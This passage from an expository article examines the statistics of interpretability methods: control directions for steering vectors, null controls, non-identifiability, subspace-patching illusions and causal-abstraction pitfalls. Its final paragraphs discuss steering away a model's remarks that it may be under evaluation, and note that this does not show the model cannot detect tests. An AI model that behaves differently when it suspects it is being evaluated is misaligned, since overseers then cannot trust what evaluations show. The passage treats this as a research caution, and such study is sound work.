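The sum runs over all tokens and is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability. Changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to about 71% and 29% gives a divergence of 0.1. Luo and colleagues averaged the divergence over neutral prompts and adjusted the strength of each vector until the average, κ, was between 0.09 and 0.11.

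For a small push of strength *c* along a direction **v**,

κ ≈ ½ *c*² **v**ᵀ*F***v**

where *F*, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. The behaviour score *s* changes by about *c* times **v** · ∇*s*, where ∇*s* is the gradient of the score. Solving the formula for *c* and substituting gives

Δ*s* ≈ √(2κ) × (**v** · ∇*s*) / √(**v**ᵀ*F***v**)

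A test of specificity should compare how much of each vector's disturbance goes into the behaviour, and fixing κ leaves that as the only difference between vectors. If length is fixed instead, **v**ᵀ*F***v** can vary freely, and a vector for which it is 100 times larger causes 100 times the divergence.

The method follows the equal-search rule for strength, because one procedure sets the strength of the real vector and every control without using the behaviour scores. But all the vectors act at the same layer, which is fair only if the choice of layer didn't depend on how well the real vector did there.

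### 960 control directions

In their main test, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with an anti-sycophancy vector built with CAA. On 128 forced-choice questions, the vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 logits. They compared the vector with 320 controls from each of three families.

Isotropic controls point in completely random directions. Subspace controls are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. Sign-randomised controls copy the construction of the real vector, except that a coin toss for each pair of examples decides which one counts as positive:

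**v** = (1/*n*) Σ ε_i **d**_i

Here **d**_i is the difference in activations for pair *i*, and ε_i is randomly +1 or −1. The cosine in the table measures how closely a control's direction matches the real vector's, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.

| Control family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat the real vector | Holm p-value | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
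| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The uncorrected p-values are 1/321 for the isotropic and subspace families and 5/321 for the sign-randomised one. Holm's correction for three comparisons multiplies the smallest by three and leaves the largest unchanged. Luo and colleagues had preregistered a significance threshold of 0.01, so the vector passed against isotropic and subspace directions and failed against sign-randomised ones. It would have passed the sign-randomised test if two controls had beaten it instead of four, or with the more common threshold of 0.05.

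The plan also required a good result on the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, and many controls in each of the three families did better, so the vector failed this test against all three. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often the test would detect a specific vector, and they treat the failure as a lack of proof rather than evidence that the effect is unspecific.

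Even the isotropic controls raised the preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real effect. Kelkar and colleagues found something similar in a larger Qwen model. Steering these models in almost any direction seems to make them somewhat less sycophantic, so comparing with the unsteered model overstates the concept's effect.

After the test, Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the real vector. Controls with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.7 had 91%. At about −0.9 the effect reversed, to −80%. The effect depends on direction, so general disruption can't be the whole explanation. But many different vectors work nearly as well as the real one. A vector for a related trait, such as stubbornness, could have a cosine of 0.3 with the real vector and easily pass the random-direction test. The grouping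 covers one behaviour at one layer, and it mixes families of controls that differ in more than their cosines.

### Why scrambled vectors stay aligned

Randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference can still leave much of the original direction. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference **d**. If 55 signs come up positive and 45 negative, the average is 0.1**d**, which is ten times shorter than the original vector but points in the same direction. Matching the KL divergence then scales it back up, and the control becomes the original vector.

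Real pairs agree only partly. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

*A* = rms(**d**_i · **u**) / rms(‖**d**_i‖)

where **u** is the direction of the real vector and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs affects the component along **u** and the total length equally, so it cancels, and collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. In the Qwen test, *A* was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. In 21 simulated combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. A random direction in a space with 5,000 dimensions has a typical cosine of only about 0.014.

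All four controls that beat the real vector were close copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so their success is poor evidence that an unrelated direction would do as well. This does not make the p-value wrong. The test checks whether it matters which example in each pair counts as positive, and its p-value is valid if swapping them makes no systematic difference under the null hypothesis. But alignment limits what a failed test means, because a control that often contains the target can't show that the target is unnecessary. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing *A* and the distribution of cosines with any such test. Both can be computed from stored activations without running the model again.

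### Checking that the test can be passed

A failed test is informative only if a specific intervention would have passed. Luo and colleagues later ran the full procedure on vectors that switch the model from English to French and on vectors that make its text less toxic. The French vectors passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the detoxifying vector passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three cases passed a more conservative check that allowed for slight violations of the swapping assumption.

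The later tests used 512 items and 999 controls per family, and randomised signs differently, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. This balance cancels whatever all the pairs have in common, so these controls should be less aligned with the real vector, and easier to beat, than controls whose signs were each chosen independently at random. The French vectors passed the revised test, but this is weaker evidence that a vector can pass the original one.

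A more direct check suggests that the original comparison was hard to pass. Luo and colleagues built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score. These directions reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families at a cosine of 0.20, but not at 0.15. The real vector's cosine was 0.154.

They also changed the situation instead of the vector. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector that makes the model more truthful should improve its answers when the user is wrong without making it contradict users who are right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, so a study with only those prompts would have counted four successes. But in three of the four, steering also lowered the score too far when the user was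 right, as it would if the vector simply made the model disagree with users.

The result depended on the measure. The only combination that passed was Qwen choosing between complete answers. In free-text answers rated by three people, DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often with steering, without a large loss for other users. Qwen improved by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance.

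### Matching the control to the claim

Each kind of control excludes a different explanation, so a comparison with random vectors alone may not show that an effect is specific. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that in Qwen, a vector meant to make the model perform a particular task had an effect of 0.544, while a random vector of the same length had an effect of 0.175. That comparison alone would have made the task vector look specific, but three structured comparison directions of the same length had effects between 0.612 and 0.665.

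*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls and puts both through the same fitting and intervention steps as the real direction. One is a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which tests whether the fitting procedure could produce the effect by itself. The other is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations, which tests whether any typical direction would work.

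Controls can also score so high that no real effect could exceed them. Some models, including common Llama and Qwen models, have a few activation dimensions with very large values, so nearly all random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance point along those dimensions. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes this problem in a test of how much a direction overlaps with a subspace for moral concepts, where such controls scored close to the maximum. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before drawing the controls removes most of the distortion.

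The average of a control family can also be misleading. Raj compared steering vectors with controls matched by length, controls built from shuffled labels and controls matched by KL divergence. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 on new data, while all three control families averaged close to zero. An average near zero can hide individual effects, because vectors that push in opposite directions cancel out. A general drop in sycophancy would also cancel out if it counted as a gain when steering away from it and a loss when steering towards it. The spread of the controls is more informative, but Raj had only 20 controls per family to estimate it.

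### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond in a standard analysis that tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, uses the story to argue for a different control, in which the researcher repeats the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, usually because its weights are random. If the analysis still produces an explanation, then getting one from the trained network is not enough to show that the mechanism is there. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classifier's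 decision. Some maps still looked plausible after the team randomised the classifier's weights.

The paper collects similar findings for newer methods. Thomas Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers. Causal methods can have the same problem, even though they intervene on the network. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can also produce explanations of random networks.

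In its own experiments, the team trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers were distinguishable from probes on the random copies.

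This does not mean that the trained layers lack the information. Words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment before the network computes anything, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. A probe on Pythia-160M's input embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers kept it slightly higher than at the start. Training the layers can explain only the difference between the trained and random networks.

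The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. An explanation *e* is then a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a certain activation. Its error is

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer from *e*)

The researcher has to state which questions count, which explanations are allowed and how *D* scores wrong answers. They then report their uncertainty, including other explanations that fit equally well, and compare the result with random networks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

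A fully random network is a poor control for most steering studies because it can't write coherent text, and so can't show the behaviour being steered, such as sycophancy. The paper suggests milder versions, such as randomising one block, rotating the activations at the layer under study or using a partly trained copy. These leave different amounts of the model intact and so test different claims. The experiments with probes don't show which version works best for interventions.

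### Features that passed every null control

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies acceptance guards, which are tests used to decide whether to accept a proposed explanation. A guard can be too easy to satisfy. One common guard for simplified models of physical systems requires the simplified variables to predict their own future. A simplification that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second guard, which checks whether the simplification preserves measurable quantities, rejected it every time.

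The team also tested a guard that successfully rejects empty candidates. They trained SAEs at two layers in each of two Pythia models and split 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAEs, 20% for giving each feature a meaning and 20% for testing that meaning by ablation. A feature's meaning was the next token whose frequency increased most, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. The guard accepted the feature if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

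For each of the four SAEs, the team tried four null candidates, including a random direction and a noisy copy of a real feature. The guard rejected all 16. They then took the 150 highest-scoring real features from each SAE and subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations. If the feature really helps to predict its token, removing it should hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions:

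*S* = (Δ*L*_token − Δ*L*_other) / standard error

Δ*L* is the increase in prediction error. The team counted a feature's meaning as supported if *S* was above 1.96 and predictions of the token got worse.

Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features tested but only 0.5% of the controls, which were features with similar activity but different meanings, tested on the same tokens. A control counted as supported only if at least two of three matched features passed, which is stricter than the rule for real features. With a single matched feature, the rate was 2%, so the stricter rule explains little of the gap. Another 195 of the original 600 features were excluded, 191 because their meanings were too rare in the last part of the text and four because they had no suitable control. For 118 of the 191, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred in only one article.

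The guard therefore picks out features with real, specific effects far more often than chance would. But more than half of the features it accepted failed the ablation test, even though it had rejected every null. Rejecting random directions is evidence that the guard can filter out empty candidates, but not that every accepted feature has the causal role its label suggests. These nulls were also easy to reject, since none scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4. Even the noisy copies had lost nearly all of the original features' scores of 137 to 187.

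Some failures may be due to the ablation test itself. As a positive control, the team removed the direction that most directly raises each token's score according to the gradient. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the real features. In the larger model, the positive control failed because removing the direction often hurt other predictions more than predictions of the token. The 90% may be too high, because the team estimated the gradients on the same text they used for the test. In another experiment, the team activated features in places where those features are normally inactive. At least one of the two methods, activation or ablation, supported 70% of the features, but activation had no matched controls.

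The team fixed the main comparison and the conditions for withdrawing the claim before the first run. That run gave 46% for selected features and 7% for controls. The team then changed the data split, the definition of a feature's meaning, the ablation and the controls, and the paper discloses these changes. The selected features' rate barely moved. The lower rate for controls comes from an analysis that the team revised after seeing the first result.

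## Does an effect that holds on new prompts show that a mechanism was found?

An effect that holds on new prompts doesn't show that a mechanism was found, because an intervention can work reliably through a process that the model doesn't normally use. Similarly, aspirin relieves headaches in patients it wasn't tested on, but that doesn't show that a lack of aspirin causes headaches.

More data improves estimation but not identification. An answer is identified if unlimited data would rule out every other answer. If someone can measure only the sum of two numbers, more measurements will estimate the sum more precisely but won't determine the two numbers. An assumption, such as that the numbers are equal, would identify them, but the answer would depend on that assumption being true.

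A researcher can run a language model with and without an intervention, so the intervention's effect can be estimated directly. It is harder to identify the mechanism, which is the route by which the model produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes. A search over directions, layers and strengths selects the combination that changes the output most, whether or not it acts through a route the model normally uses. The more freedom the search has, the more likely it is to find some other route that changes the output.

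### One vector, four behaviours

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Chris Olah of Anthropic spelled out two parts of it in 2024, that adding a concept's vector should add the concept and that a longer vector should mean more of it.

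Hewitt learned the vector by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the vector's numbers to improve a score, rather than by averaging differences in activations. The score improves when the vector makes a set of target responses more likely. It also includes a KL penalty, which normally keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original's. One of the four tasks was to make the model write in a negative tone, for instance when asked for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop. Training produced one direction **v** and four strengths. Adding α₁**v** steers the model towards the first task alone, adding α₂**v** steers it towards the second alone, and so on.

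Changing the strength moves an activation along a straight line, and the later layers are non-linear, so they can respond differently at different points on that line. A direction in a large model has thousands of adjustable numbers, and training only has to set them so that the line passes through four suitable points.

The result means that the hypothesis has to specify the strength. Suppose a researcher sweeps the strength of this vector, looking for negative sentiment. They settle on α₁, confirm the effect on new prompts and call **v** the negative-sentiment direction. A colleague using the same vector for a different task would settle on α₂, confirm that effect too and publish a different label. Each has a sound estimate of the effect at one strength but no evidence about the direction in general. If a direction represents a concept, the concept should fade as the strength falls through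 values the sweep rejected, and unrelated behaviours should not appear.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Testing each vector separately on new prompts would not reveal this.

One could object that these vectors are unnatural: Hewitt trained them to behave oddly, so they may reveal little about vectors that come from averages or sparse autoencoders. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider those vectors more natural. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and learned vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

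Performance is a good reason to steer with learned vectors, but it doesn't show whether a model uses those directions itself. Averaging also leaves far less freedom to design a vector that produces four behaviours. The experiments therefore show what a search can find, but not how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear but objects to relying on linearity as a general rule.

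*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, even for a researcher with full access to the layer being steered. For example, if later layers ignore some direction, adding any amount of it to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. Behaviour alone therefore can't show which of these vectors, if any, the model uses.

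### A route that is normally dormant

A direction might count as natural if activations vary along it on ordinary prompts and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can appear to meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions that each meet only one.

They studied subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from another run. With a single direction **v** of length one, the patched activation is

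**h**_patched = **h** + (**h′** · **v** − **h** · **v**) **v**

where **h** comes from the current run and **h′** from the other one. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The signal travels through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The unit *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input but the output would change if its value did.

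The illusion requires only the two units that contribute nothing to the output on ordinary inputs. For an input of 1, the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) is (1, 0), and for an input of 5 it is (5, 0). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from the run on 5. Patching *h*₁ moves the pair to (5, 0), but the output stays at 1. Patching *h*₂ replaces zero with zero, so the output doesn't change either. But patching along the diagonal between the *h*₁ and *h*₂ axes moves the pair to (3, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

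The diagonal patch works because *h*₁ differs between the runs and the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change in *h*₂. No ordinary input can produce the pair (3, 2), so the network never uses this route without the patch. The patch still gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so it would score 100% on any held-out set.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction. Patching along this direction should make the model act as if the names had appeared in the other order. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which has no significant role in the published circuit, and in the residual stream just after it.

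| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP has many disconnected directions because its output weights map 3,072 numbers to 768, so a subspace containing at least three-quarters of the dimensions has no effect on the output.

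Patching one direction in the layer removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching the whole layer, which copies everything in it, slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for subspace patching. They expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

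In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, argue that the effect is a fact about the network's geometry and that "illusion" is the wrong word. Ordinary inputs cause variation in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. They apply the test to *h*₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching *h*₃ gives an output of 5, but patching only its connected part gives 1.8, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

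That figure depends on the length of the direction. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version. If the direction is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output returns to 5 and *h*₃ passes, but so does the diagonal. The small network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part from either *h*₃ or the diagonal leaves that same direction. So the test can't distinguish a real route from a false one in this network, although it can in GPT-2, whose MLP weights have hundreds of connected directions.

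Wu and colleagues also point out that a network computing *x* − *x* + *x* can legitimately be described as copying its input in either of two ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units of their example swaps the roles of the real and false directions, but they answer that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

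The two teams also disagree about the GPT-2 result, in which 4.2% of answers switched. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right and their own studies often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, so one that moves the log-odds halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

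The low success rate is a good reason not to present the MLP direction as an explanation of the task, but it doesn't explain why patching a single direction has more effect than patching the whole layer. The whole-layer patch is more direct evidence of whether this layer normally supplies the model with information about which name came first, and it suggests that the layer does not. The layer could in principle contain two copies of the signal that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

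### Matching any network to any algorithm

In distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "which name came first", and looks for an alignment map that translates the network's activations into those variables. The researcher then replaces one variable's value with its value on another input, translates the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

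*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output. The formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs.

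The conditions suggest how a match can be perfect even though the map is running the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from them, run the algorithm and record the value of each variable. After a swap, it only needs to translate the new values back to some activation that leads to the required output, and one always exists.

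Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do it. Earlier work had found that in small networks trained to compare pairs of objects, the first layer was easier to align than later ones. That difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

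Testing on new prompts can catch overfitting, because a map learned from a limited sample may fail on new inputs. But the map in the theorem is correct for every input, so it would pass any such test.

Restricting the maps, for example to linear functions, removes the theorem's trivial matches. The conclusion then depends on the assumption that the model encodes information linearly, which Hewitt's results make less certain. A linear map can also find a direction that the model doesn't use, as DAS did in GPT-2's MLP. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They did find that simpler maps could achieve a perfect match as training progressed, so reporting accuracy for maps of several complexities, on both trained and random networks, would be more informative than reporting the best score.

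### Several perfect explanations

More than one explanation may fit, even when all of them come from the same restricted set. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs have only four possible combinations, so there are no unseen cases and, in effect, no estimation error.

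They call an explanation identifiable if only one explanation passes fixed standards of validity. They then applied the standards that interpretability researchers use, in both of the usual orders.

Some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits in a network that computes XOR and found many that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For a given circuit, they also found several ways to assign logical operations to its neurons that were fully consistent with the activations. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms, and both aligned perfectly with the network, each in several places.

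Mahale's 15,840 analysis settings produced conflicting circuits partly because the settings differed. In this study, the team held the goal and the standards fixed, so a choice of metric or threshold can't explain the disagreement. All the explanations scored perfectly, and more data could not rule out any of them.

The experiments covered only Boolean functions and tiny networks. A large language model has many more subsets of components, too many for the team to check, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. It's debatable whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people manipulate it, imposing stricter criteria, or requiring several kinds of evidence to agree. Under the first option, a researcher can keep using a circuit that predicts well, but can't call it the circuit that the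 model uses. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, three of the same researchers later argued that non-identifiability helps explain why the field's findings vary so much and often fail to generalise.

### Which assumptions researchers disclose

Researchers can still draw conclusions about mechanisms if they state the assumptions that rule out the alternatives. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how often they do so. Their May 2026 audit covered ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper on four questions.

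| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | None gave a basis; two made an explicit causal claim and eight an implicit one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a dedicated section; six discussed them partly and four not at all |
| Is there a test that could show the assumptions to be false? | None had a full test; three had a partial sensitivity analysis |
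| Does a validation score stand in for an identification argument? | Yes in five, partly in three and no in two |

Lin and Liu argue that a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, measures what changed when researchers intervened, and that a separate argument has to explain why the change points to one particular mechanism. For activation patching, that argument's assumptions include that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, which turned out to be false in GPT-2's MLP. For sparse autoencoders, they include that the dictionary recovers the model's own features and not an arbitrary alternative. Patrick Leask and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2025, when they found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Only two papers in the audit clearly separated validating an effect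 from identifying a mechanism, and both, including Makelov and colleagues' study, were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

The audit illustrates a habit better than it measures how common the habit is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say the sample can't support estimates for the whole field. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard borrowed from economics, and a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere.

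Lin and Liu later had two people independently code 30 papers, and they report that none had a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't establish what the main text contained. When judging whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed only 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that the abstracts didn't contain enough information to decide.

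### When the aim is to control the model

None of this matters much to someone who only wants a model to behave differently. An engineer who wants shorter answers from a chatbot can try 256 settings, keep the best and measure it once on fresh prompts. Engineers choose learning rates the same way, without expecting the best rate to explain how the network works. If a hundred vectors work equally well, the engineer can use any of them. The main obligation is to report an honest test score.

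In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* endorsed this way of working and announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that it thinks matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, and tracks its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only after those have failed. It also supports exploring out of curiosity, as long as researchers limit the time they spend on it and validate their findings on a proxy task.

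*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) defends the change with an example from Anthropic, where simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods in research on whether a Claude Sonnet model was aware of being evaluated. Nanda was also one of the three researchers who described the subspace-patching illusion. The two positions are compatible, because an intervention can easily succeed for the wrong reason, and that is a good reason to judge it by a task that matters in its own right. Hewitt gives similar advice based on the failures of linearity, and urges researchers to concentrate on strong evaluations and on what works best for controlling and monitoring models.

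A proxy task also reveals some weaknesses of a tuned result. Comparing steering with a well-written prompt on the task will show if steering does no better, however good the explanation of the vector is. The researcher still has to avoid tuning on the test examples.

A successful fact edit may be a good way to update a model, but it is poor evidence about where the model stored the original fact. In fact editing, researchers change a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a different answer, for instance about where a landmark is. Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers where the fact apparently isn't stored. Makelov and colleagues link fact editing to their illusion by showing that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can also succeed by activating a dormant route.

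A test score doesn't cover uses that the test left out. An operator who increases a steering vector's strength after testing it assumes that this will produce more of the same behaviour, and one who adds a second vector assumes that the effects will combine. Hewitt's experiments show that either assumption can fail, so each new strength or combination needs its own test.

These limits matter most when a test score supports a claim about safety. Suppose steering makes a model stop mentioning that it might be in an evaluation. Tests on new prompts can show how often the mentions disappear, and comparing the model's actions with and without steering can show whether its behavior changes in those evaluations. Neither result shows that the steering vector represents the model's belief that it is being tested, or that the model has no other way to detect a test. A developer who needs to know how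 the model will act outside evaluations would have to assume one of these or find separate evidence for it.
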